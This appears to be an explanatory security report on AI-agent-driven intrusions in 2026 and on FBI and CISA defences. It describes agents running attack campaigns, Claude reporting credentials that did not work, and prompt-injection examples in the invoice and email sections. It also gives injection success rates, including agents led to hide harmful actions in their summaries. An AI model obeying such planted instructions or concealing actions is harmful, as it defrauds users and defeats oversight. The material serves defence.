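The best earlier measurement of human involvement comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic could see how the group used the model and estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The human operators stepped in at roughly four to six decision points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from surveying a target to attacking it. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the operators could not simply trust its results.

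The 2026 cases have no comparable percentage, but the published accounts do show a division of labor.

| Case | What agents did | What people did | Source for the human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Mapped systems, cracked accounts, copied records | Assembled the framework from two open-source projects | Tenable |
| UAT-10147 | Produced plans and scripts, diagnosed failures | Built AI into their own intrusion work | CyberExperts |
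| Storm-0940 | Guessed passwords, signed in as applications, changed permissions | Chose targets and oversaw the runs | The Hacker News |
| Vapor Panda | Planned and ran parallel intrusions, changed route when blocked | Directed the hierarchy of agents | Trent |

These attacks were more autonomous in some parts of the work than in others. Agents issued nearly all the commands in the Vapor Panda campaign. They issued 1,500 an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to have approved each one, so the human "oversight" must have meant following general progress and stepping in occasionally. But people decided to attack foreign ministries and had a use for whatever the agents found there.

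Agents can also carry an attack through several stages. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search public code for application credentials. Agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the affected organizations. Arghire also reports Google's findings that a framework turned software flaws into working attacks, a step that used to need a specialist.

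The strongest claims go further than this evidence. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) calls the Taiwan operation apparently the first "fully autonomous, end-to-end" AI attack on a government, but also describes "minimal human oversight", which implies some human involvement. That involvement may have come between the twelve waves. If an operator reviewed the results and started each new wave, that person was still running the campaign, even if it took little typing.

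Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) uses similarly strong language, saying that Talos researchers have seen frameworks automate the full attack chain. But it also predicts that the tools will "most likely" evolve to move through networks and steal data autonomously, which implies that the automation Talos had seen did not usually cover those later stages.

The FBI's phrase "largely automated" fairly describes the work between choosing a target and gaining access. There is less evidence of automation in the later stages, though the Taiwan case and Microsoft's observations inside customers' tenants show that agents sometimes handle those too. None of these accounts describes software that chose its own victims or started a campaign without a person behind it.

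### Can beginners now run complex intrusions?

The FBI cites other publications, but no particular attacker, to support its claim about attackers with minimal expertise. Cisco Talos also says that such frameworks lower the skill required. This is plausible, since the agents supply much of the technique.

Most of the documented users of ARTEX are experienced attackers. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the tool: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Sleet" for groups linked to North Korea and "Typhoon" for groups linked to China. Salt Typhoon was already notorious for breaking into American telephone companies. Microsoft says these groups used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing. Similarly, KIberblick says Vapor Panda probably adopted ARTEX to gain more footholds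 in less time, not to pursue a new kind of mission.

That is not strong evidence that beginners are failing, because the sample overrepresents experienced attackers. Security companies watch established groups closely and write about attacks on ministries and banks. If a beginner used ARTEX to break into a furniture wholesaler, probably nobody would publish a report about it. The attacker in the South Korean case remains unidentified, so that case isn't evidence either way.

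Breaking in is also only part of a successful crime. An attacker has to choose a worthwhile target, hide the servers involved, and turn stolen data into money or intelligence. Vapor Panda had years of experience and still left its agents' transcripts where CrowdStrike could find them. A beginner may now get into systems that were out of reach a year ago but still leave evidence behind through similar or worse mistakes.

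The FBI makes a narrower claim in the same alert, that small groups can now run simultaneous campaigns on a scale they couldn't manage before. The case evidence supports this claim much better. A single ARTEX server attacked organizations in 14 countries within eleven days, and eight agents worked through 21 government systems in four days. So far, the best-documented effect of these tools is that people who already know how to break into networks can attack many more of them at once.

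## Why does the FBI start with systems reachable from the Internet?

An attacker who has no access yet can only target systems reachable from the Internet. The FBI's December notice therefore lists reducing the number of these systems as its first immediate action, and CISA's list starts with the same step. Security agencies gave this advice long before AI agents existed, but it matters more now because the agents make it practical for attackers to examine systems they used to ignore.

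### What cheap searching changes

Cheap AI agents put neglected systems at risk because they can make an attack profitable even when the system itself hasn't changed. Suppose a close examination of an old supplier portal has a one in ten chance of finding a way in, and the portal's contents are worth $5,000 to a criminal. The expected reward is $500, so the examination isn't worthwhile if it takes $2,000 worth of a specialist's time, but it is if an AI agent can do it for $20.

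In its November alert, the FBI says that ARTEX "excels at" finding and exploiting systems that get less security attention than an organization's main applications. Its examples are partner and supplier portals, mobile back ends (the servers behind phone apps), employee applications, sales-support systems, old services, connections to other companies' software, and applications that business units set up themselves.

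Systems reachable from the Internet are often weak because organizations neglect them. For example, a department hires a contractor to build a booking form, the contractor leaves, and the central IT team never hears about the form. Security reviews focus on the main website, because a failure there would be embarrassing.

Some of the reported break-ins fit this pattern. *FBI warns autonomous AI frameworks target government* (Reyes, 2026) lists attacks in which ARTEX users got into European Commission systems for staff records, medical reimbursements and translations. These are back-office services, but that doesn't mean the Commission had forgotten or neglected them.

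### Inventory and removal

The FBI asks organizations to list every Internet-facing application, including the peripheral kinds that ARTEX is good at finding. An organization can't repair, test or switch off a system it doesn't know exists.

Attackers also make inventories of systems reachable from the Internet. The FBI found that activity linked to the addresses in its December notice included extensive use of Certificate Transparency data, which are public logs of the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. Each certificate names the site it covers, so a portal that everyone at the company has forgotten can still appear in the logs, and an attacker may have a more complete list of the company's systems than the company does. Defenders can search the same logs and compare the results with their cloud bills and domain records.

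A list also goes out of date unless someone is responsible for each entry. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who recommends a named owner for every public application and regular tests of who can log in and what they can reach. His company sells application testing, but his reasoning is sound. He points out that no supplier will issue a patch for a password that an organization's own developers wrote into their code. ARTEX users have got in through such passwords.

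Switching a system off also removes flaws nobody has found yet, which patching can't do. If the furniture wholesaler had shut down its old supplier portal, the agent could not have got the database password there. The company should still change the password, in case someone copied it earlier.

Other systems are in use but don't need to be reachable from the Internet. Cyber Florida's *Florida Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Intelligence* relays a warning from the US Environmental Protection Agency about attacks on Internet-facing industrial controllers at water treatment plants in several states. These small computers operate equipment such as pumps and valves. A plant's engineers may need to reach a controller from home, but they can use a private connection.

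### Administration, publishing and source code

The FBI singles out systems that give an attacker a lot of power, such as cloud administration consoles, the management pages of network devices, backup platforms and hypervisor consoles, which control many virtual machines at once. It wants organizations to restrict these and similar services to trusted networks or dedicated connections.

Someone who logs in to one of these consoles as an administrator can create accounts, change settings or delete backups without exploiting a software flaw. If the login page is public, anyone in the world can try a leaked password on it. Restricting the page to a trusted network means an attacker has to get into that network first. SANS, a security training organization, published a comment making the same case against putting a firewall's management controls on the public network, on the grounds that "the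 convenience does not justify the risk."

Publishing and deployment systems put new versions of software into service. An attacker who controls one can run code on the organization's servers or send altered software to its customers. The November alert reports that ARTEX users ran commands through Kudu, a management tool for applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It also says agents used exposed cloud credentials to modify the systems that distributed an iPhone app.

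Criminals were attacking the software supply chain before the ARTEX alerts. In another 2026 alert, the FBI described a criminal group called TeamPCP that inserted malicious code into legitimate software packages, including widely used developer tools. One such change can reach every organization that installs the package.

For these systems, the December notice recommends turning off basic authentication wherever publishing doesn't require it. Basic authentication accepts a username and password with each request, so an attacker with a stolen password can get in. The FBI also recommends limiting publishing credentials to authorized staff and systems. According to ThaiCERT's *FBI Warns TeamPCP Compromised Developer Tools to Steal Cloud Credentials*, the FBI's advice on TeamPCP calls for stronger sign-in for every account that can publish code.

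Finally, the FBI recommends limiting access to source-code systems to approved places such as management networks. An attacker who can change the code can plant malicious code in the next release. Read-only access also helps attackers, because code often contains passwords and reading it makes flaws easier to find. CD Foundation's *Protect the Software (PS)*, a guide to secure development, gives theft and the search for vulnerabilities as reasons to restrict access to private code.

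This risk is also several years old. HSToday's *Cyber Actors Target Misconfigured SonarQube Instances to Access Proprietary Source Code* reproduces an FBI warning that attackers had been stealing code from government agencies and companies since April 2020 through badly configured copies of a code-review tool. *ASD alerts about targeting of online code repositories* (Pollock, 2025) reports that Australia's cyber security agency warned in September 2025 of increased attacks on online code repositories, in which intruders then searched for passwords and other secrets. Restricting private repositories doesn't help against the ARTEX users who searched public code for credentials, because developers had already exposed those credentials themselves.

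The November alert gives similar advice, with some additions. *SecBlog Weekly 012* (Reed, 2026) lists limits on how quickly anyone can query business applications, and alerts triggered when a visitor requests records in numerical order. Both measures target a common flaw that lets someone open another customer's file by changing the number in a request. The FBI also advised scanning code for embedded secrets.

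### A worked example

A hypothetical county government maintains 40 public applications and has forgotten another 12. Suppose a patient examination has a 1% chance of finding a way into each maintained application and a 10% chance for each forgotten one. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the chances are independent.

A human attacker who examines only the county's five best-known applications has about a 5% chance of getting in. Against the same defenses, an attacker whose agents examine all 52 has a chance of 1 − (0.99⁴⁰ × 0.90¹²), or about 81%.

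The county then follows the FBI's advice. It takes an inventory and finds the 12 forgotten applications. It switches off eight of them, along with three known ones that nobody uses. Nine others, including two of the forgotten ones, serve only staff or administrators, so the county moves them to a private network. It then repairs the two neglected applications that are still public.

| After this step | Public applications | Neglected ones among them | Chance of a way in |
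|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52 | 12 | 81% |
| Inventory | 52 | 12 | 81% |
| Removal | 41 | 4 | 55% |
| Restriction | 32 | 2 | 40% |
| Repair | 32 | 0 | 28% |

The inventory doesn't lower the risk by itself, which may be why organizations put it off, but the other steps depend on it. Most of the benefit comes from dealing with the 12 neglected applications. If the county had repaired all 12 and left everything public, the risk would have fallen to about 41%, almost as low as it was after removing and restricting systems.

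A 28% chance of a break-in is still high. The table covers only attacks from the public Internet, so it leaves out attacks by someone who reaches the private network with a stolen remote-access password. The county therefore still needs ways to limit what an intruder can do.

### How do these intrusions begin?

The FBI's November alert lists 15 methods by which ARTEX users gained initial access. Eleven are weaknesses in web applications, including administrator passwords left in a page's code. Two exploit trusted connections from partners or suppliers, and two rely on weak, leaked or stolen credentials. The list supports starting with public applications, but it is only a rough guide because it doesn't show how often attackers used each method.

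Reyes reports that Switzerland's national cyber security centre had confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, four of which were break-ins. That is too few to show which way in is most common, even with full details of all five.

A ConnectWise customer could have removed every forgotten portal and still faced the attack, because Storm-0940 came through an application the customer had approved. The group's password guesses failed, and it got in with stolen application credentials. Todd concludes that the attackers logged in rather than broke in. He quotes Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, who treats the threat as a problem of identities and permissions. BeyondTrust sells products for managing both, but the case does support Haber's view.

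One campaign isn't enough evidence that stolen credentials matter more than exposed applications. The two often occur together, as in the furniture wholesaler's break-in, which an investigator could record under either heading. Reducing exposure is still a sensible place to start because it removes one of the places where attackers find credentials.

### What CISA recommends

CISA's alert is shorter than the FBI's notice and doesn't single out publishing or source-code systems. It includes more about limiting the damage when an attacker gets in.

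CISA recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, meaning a login that needs more than a password and that a fake website can't capture. Passkeys and hardware security keys meet this standard because they respond only to the genuine site. CISA also wants organizations to retire older login methods, since an attacker can choose any that still accepts a password alone. These measures protect people's accounts, but software that signs in by itself can't tap a security key, so machine accounts need other protections.

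Under the principle of least privilege, each account or system gets only the permissions its job requires. CISA applies this to public-facing equipment, which should reach only the internal resources it needs. The county's dog-licence application, for example, needs access to the licence database but not to payroll.

Network segmentation puts boundaries between parts of a network, so that a break-in on one side doesn't give access to the other. It supports least privilege when an attacker takes over the whole server rather than just the application's account. If the attacker then tries to reach the payroll system from that server, the boundary blocks the connection.

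These measures overlap with the FBI's, and an organization can follow both. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) combines the two agencies' recommendations into one list, which also includes reviewing how software accounts sign in and storing logs where attackers can't alter them. The FBI gives more detail on which systems to take off the Internet, while CISA gives more on what to do about the systems that stay online.

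### Services that have to stay public

Many applications can't go behind a private network. A county has to let residents pay taxes online, and a wholesaler has to let suppliers send invoices. Where removing a system from the Internet isn't feasible, CISA recommends compensating controls, which are substitute protections that reduce a risk without removing its cause.

For a supplier portal, the company could put a separate login in front of the application, limit how many requests each visitor can make, and keep the server in its own network segment. An agent without an account could then reach only the login page. The request limit would slow down an agent that had an account, and the segment would contain some of the damage if the agent broke in.

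These measures don't fix flaws in the portal itself. If a logged-in supplier can open another supplier's invoices, an attacker with one stolen account can get past the extra login and exploit the same flaw. Request limits are also easier to avoid when the traffic comes from many addresses, and the FBI found attackers sending password guesses through proxies, which hide where traffic comes from. The extra login page is also an Internet-facing system that someone has to maintain.

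Compensating controls are therefore reasonable for a tax-payment site that thousands of people use, but switching off an old portal that nobody needs is cheaper and works better. The controls also can't protect an application that is missing from the inventory, because nobody will know to add them.

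## How do machine accounts and a company's own AI tools let attackers in?

Taking systems off the Internet does little to stop an attacker who already has a working key or can get a company's own software to carry out the attack. Both problems are worse when software has more permissions than its task needs. The FBI's December notice treats machine accounts and internal AI tools as separate concerns, but removing the permissions they don't use is much of the remedy for both.

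### Why misuse of a machine account looks normal

Most business software has to sign in to other software. The furniture wholesaler's backup program, for example, uses a machine account, often called a service account, to connect to the company's cloud storage every night and copy the day's orders. It proves its identity with a key or an access token, a string of characters that the storage system accepts in place of a password. In most systems, anyone who copies the string can use it.

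Security teams often notice a stolen employee login because the employee seems to be working at 3 a.m. or from another continent. These signs are less useful for a backup program's account, because the program normally works at 3 a.m., runs from a cloud provider's addresses and makes thousands of requests in a row. The account usually has no second login prompt because nobody is there to answer it. An attacker with the account's key also doesn't need malware, so antivirus software has nothing to detect.

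Attackers who take over a machine account don't always behave like the program that normally uses it. According to the FBI's November alert, ARTEX agents tested stolen cloud credentials with checks that took less than a second. They wrote and deleted test files, and did trial runs of changes without carrying them out. These actions would be unusual for a backup program that has made the same few requests for two years. But a company can only recognize them as unusual if it knows what each machine account normally does, and sometimes nobody remembers who created the account.

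These accounts also tend to accumulate more permissions than they need. A developer who can't get a program to work gives it broad access, and once it works, nobody narrows that access for fear of breaking something.

People can hand over similar access by mistake. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes attackers who have posed as officials or journalists in messages to prominent people since late 2025. They send a link that appears to lead to a file-sharing service but involves an application they control. A victim who agrees to the application's request gives it a token that grants access to the account, so the attackers don't need the password.

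### What a 15-minute token changes

The FBI wants organizations to replace permanent machine credentials with tokens that expire quickly and permit only one task. Suppose the wholesaler's backup program, which only needs to read the order files, uses a permanent key that can read and change everything in the cloud account. The company could replace that key with a token that lasts 15 minutes and can only read those files.

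| | Permanent key to everything | 15-minute token for the order files |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief can do | Read, change or delete any data, and create new accounts | Read the order files |
| How long a stolen copy works | Until someone replaces the key | 15 minutes at most |
| A copy left in old code | Still works | Expired long ago |
| An attacker who controls the backup server | Has the whole cloud account | Can request new tokens, but only for the order files |

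The time limit works best against credentials that attackers collect now and use later, such as the ones ARTEX users searched for in public code. It works less well against an agent that is already active. CrowdStrike measured 1,500 commands an hour in the Vapor Panda campaign. At that rate, agents could issue 375 commands before the token expired, which may be enough to copy all the orders. The narrow permission helps more in that case, because an agent can't use read access to one store to take control of the account, however many commands it issues.

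The main remaining weakness, described in the table's last row, is how a program proves it is genuine to the service that issues its tokens. If it uses a stored secret, an attacker who steals the secret can request tokens from anywhere, so the company still has what amounts to a permanent key. The ConnectWise attackers had something similar, the credentials of applications with standing access to customers' tenants.

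A better method is for the cloud platform to verify the identity of the machine running the program, so that there is no secret to copy. The attacker must then keep control of that machine. Someone who did so for a week could renew the token 672 times and read every new order, but couldn't change any of them. Each renewal also leaves a record, and defenders can stop the renewals in one place.

Short-lived tokens make the service that issues them a more valuable target. The service signs each token with a key, and anyone who steals that key can create tokens with whatever permissions and expiry date they like. The November alert describes an attacker who forged an administrator's token using authentication keys that the victim hadn't changed. Organizations that adopt short-lived tokens still have to guard a few long-lived secrets and replace them regularly.

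### How an invoice can give orders

A company can give an AI tool too much authority in the same way. Suppose the wholesaler has a tool that reads suppliers' invoices, updates the accounts and schedules payments. The tool's language model receives both the company's instructions and the invoice as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish which words it should treat as instructions.

An attacker can exploit a company's AI tools without logging in to anything. For example, the attacker could send an invoice with a passage, which a person would probably overlook, stating that the supplier has a new bank account. If the tool processing the invoice treats the passage as an instruction, it updates the supplier's record, and the next payment meant for the supplier goes to the attacker. An attacker could similarly use a support ticket to instruct a customer-service tool to include another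 customer's details in its reply.

This is prompt injection, which specialists call "indirect" when the text comes from material the tool reads rather than from its user. Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September 2026. An email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal mail, and an AI agent reads them when the user asks it to summarize the inbox. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

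### Why the FBI wants a barrier in the design

Under the FBI's rule, a tool that reads untrusted outside material must be "architecturally barred" from making payments, modifying records or changing settings without human validation. Instructing the model never to change bank details without asking is less reliable, because the model receives that instruction as text alongside the attacker's and sometimes follows the wrong one. If the tool has no permission to write to the supplier database, the model can't change the database even if it follows the attacker's instruction.

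For the wholesaler, this means splitting the work so that the AI tool only reads the invoice and drafts a change, using a token that permits nothing else. An employee sees the draft on a separate screen and approves or rejects it. A program with no language model in it then makes the approved change. The approval has to go directly from the employee to that program, because if the AI tool relayed it, an attacker's text could make the tool report an approval that nobody gave.

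The rule's three categories leave out data theft, a serious harm that an attacker can cause without making a payment or changing a record. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker's hidden instructions could use the flaw to extract data without the user doing anything. A company that follows the FBI's wording exactly should therefore also limit what its tools can read and where they can send it.

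### How often does prompt injection work?

A public competition offered $40,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants placed text in an email, file or web page that the agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about a critical contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

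The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. The participants had an advantage because they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single exchange, not an estimate of how often real attacks occur.

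A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, which used only very strong attacks. A single attempt got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would get through about 99% of the time. The lower figure of 63% suggests that the model resists some attacks however often the attacker repeats them.

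Newer models resist attacks that researchers have already collected much better than older ones do. In Anthropic's system card, an attacker with 15 tries from Gray Swan's collection had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Anthropic also reported harder tests, in which results for the same model varied greatly.

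| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer's screen and mouse | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% |

The stronger attacker had trained on the same 40 coding tasks that Gray Swan used in the test, and it had 200 attempts at each, an advantage real attackers rarely have. All its successes were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filters had diverted requests to that model when they looked related to hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But the filters divert customers' requests in the same way, so the higher rate is the relevant one for a company deciding how far to trust the product.

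In the browsing test, the safeguards inspected both incoming material and outgoing actions, and they stopped every attack. But those attacks came from earlier work against a different, older model. The result shows that the safeguards can stop known kinds of attack, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop new ones designed to get around them.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* comes closer to office work. It inserts attacks into professional tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and bases them on attacks the company's researchers had found in real products. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5. The average over the first 21 models was 34.9%. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from alarming results, but the large differences between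 models are useful to a company choosing one.

Attacks that arrive through outside material are harder to stop than direct ones. Cross reports OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 worked. More training may not close that gap by itself. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) covers research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

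These percentages come from tests with different attacks, tasks and numbers of tries, so the wholesaler can't average them to estimate its own risk. But none of the tests supports letting a model that reads strangers' invoices control payments without supervision, and that is enough to justify the FBI's rule.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence of actual harm. *メールを介したプロンプトインジェクション攻撃が企業のAIを標的にする仕組みと、それが重要な理由* (Addison, 2026), a post for the security company Darktrace, reported in May 2026 that there were still very few confirmed cases. Attackers' interest has grown since then. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

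SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the security company Check Point's finding that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Some of the detected attempts may have failed or been researchers' tests. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One team targeted Claude's browser extension, and another planted false information in an agent's memory.

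Untrusted text can come from an established supplier as well as from an anonymous email. In one confirmed case, reported in The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud provider had been sending AI agents prompts that requested local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop.

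The FBI's wording reflects the difference in evidence. In its December notice, the agency says adversaries are hijacking machine accounts, but only that they "can" hide prompts in invoices and tickets. An organization that can't do everything at once should therefore usually secure its machine accounts first, unless it has already given an AI tool control of money or important records.

### Changing credentials without an outage

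The most immediate risk of replacing a permanent key is that something stops working. The wholesaler might cancel the backup program's old key and discover the next morning that the supplier portal and the delivery schedule had been using it too. Fear of this is a good part of why companies keep old keys.

The company can reduce the risk by checking the storage system's logs to see which programs use the key, then moving them to tokens one at a time while the old key still works. It cancels the key only after the logs show no more use. A week without use isn't enough, because some programs run only once a month or once a year.

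With short-lived tokens, an outage of the token service stops every program that depends on it within 15 minutes. Running a backup copy of the service helps, as does renewing each token well before it expires. For a system that must not stop, such as one that controls hospital equipment, an hour-long token may be a sensible compromise if its permissions are narrow.

### When people approve everything

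People who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests were probably harmless, so the percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness.

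In a test reported by the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a program that judges whether each command is safe, caught 89% of the same commands. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber had already argued, when the approval rate was 93%, that this kind of human check was not a meaningful control.

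The test suggests that a company can't achieve the purpose of the FBI's rule by adding an "approve" button to everything. If people and the classifier miss dangerous commands independently, using both would let through 9.5% of them, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agents run longer without interruption, and results from programmers approving commands may not apply to accountants approving payments.

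People pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but accepted nearly all its individual requests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the automated checks handle all of his coding but personally reviews each comment the agent sends to other teams. Companies can similarly reserve human approval for payments, changes to important records and new permissions, and leave routine steps to automated checks.

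Most of the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition left no trace in the agent's final answer, so an employee who relies on the AI tool's summary of a request may approve what the attacker wants. The approval screen should instead use the company's records and show, for instance, the supplier's old and new bank accounts side by side. The employee can then call the supplier on a number the company already had.

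Attackers can also exploit the fact that a user may approve a tool once without approving each thing it does. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a malicious add-on posed as a source of random facts. The add-on changed how an AI assistant used a separate WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved, and the assistant sent the user's message history to a stranger.

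### Keeping some of the automation

Restricting AI tools removes part of the reason for buying them. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated area, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Human approval also takes staff time. If the wholesaler received 400 invoices a day and an employee spent two minutes on each, approvals would take more than 13 hours a day.

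The company can save most of that time by relying on an earlier human decision. An employee already approves each purchase order, which fixes the supplier and the price. The AI tool reads the invoice, and a conventional program pays it only if the invoice matches an approved order, the warehouse has recorded the delivery, and the money is going to the bank account on file. A person reviews the rest. If 5% of invoices fail the checks, that leaves 20 a day, or 40 minutes' work.

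This arrangement arguably meets the FBI's rule, since a person has validated each payment before the AI tool sees the invoice. A hidden instruction could still make the tool misread an invoice, but at worst the company would pay a known supplier money it already owed. The savings disappear for work that has no equivalent of a purchase order, such as deciding whether a customer deserves a refund. For that work, the company has to either pay for careful review or accept some fraud below a limit, say $50. Skipping review below the limit would depart from the FBI's rule, and an attacker with AI agents could submit thousands of small claims, so the company would also need to cap the daily total.

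## Why rank weaknesses by where they lead instead of by severity score?

Even after an organization takes systems off the Internet and narrows its software's permissions, it will have more weaknesses than it can repair at once. Defenders traditionally repair software flaws in order of severity score, which rates how bad each flaw is by itself. The FBI advises against "simply working down generic severity lists", because automated attackers can chain minor misconfigurations into administrative control. It wants defenders to start with the weaknesses on paths to critical systems and sensitive data. CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks* describes this as judging each weakness by the access it could give an attacker.

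### More flaws than anyone can repair

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another counter, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both count CVE numbers, public identifiers that each stand for one flaw in a particular product. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had forecast only roughly 66,000 at mid-year.

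VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Some of it comes from more organizations being able to issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks.

Attackers use few of these flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited ones was about 1.4% of the number newly published (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The share of this year's flaws that attackers eventually use may be different, because exploitation can start years after publication. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and fell because publication grew faster than exploitation. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much as in the two previous years.

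Exploitation has grown faster by Google's count. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is about two thirds more per month, but monthly disclosures doubled between January and August. By either count, most of the extra flaws have so far created work for defenders without helping attackers much.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to complete a repair was 43 days.

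The gap looks even wider for flaws found by AI. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the public ledger of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use AI to search important software for flaws. The ledger held 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

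Dividing 217 by 37,966 exaggerates the problem, since developers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists 4,866 flaws reported to developers but not yet marked fixed. By 30 November, 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects had been fixed, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Even so, 12% is low, and customers aren't protected until they install the patches.

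### What the usual rankings measure

Most severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much harm the attack can do. A flaw is easier to exploit if, for instance, the attack works over a network and without a password. A score of 9.8 typically means anyone who can reach the system can take it over.

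A weakness has the same published CVSS score on a bank's main server as on a spare machine. CVSS has optional adjustments for an organization's own circumstances, but someone has to work them out for each system.

That limitation matters less to people who have to set one rule for everybody. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Severity is a reasonable basis for these deadlines because Anthropic can't know what an attacker could reach through each user's copy of the software, whereas the wholesaler knows or can find out what is reachable through its own.

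CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used, so a listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous. But a flaw's absence from the catalog is only weak evidence that it is safe. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 newly listed flaws on them. Garrity reports that CISA's catalog contained only 12 of those flaws.

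OpenEMR, free software for medical records, is a more recent example. Attackers began exploiting five of its flaws on VulnCheck's decoys within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers on 8 November, according to *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026). On 4 December CISA's catalog still contained no OpenEMR flaws. VulnCheck sells exploitation data and maintains a rival list, so it benefits from showing the gaps in CISA's, but it observed these attacks directly.

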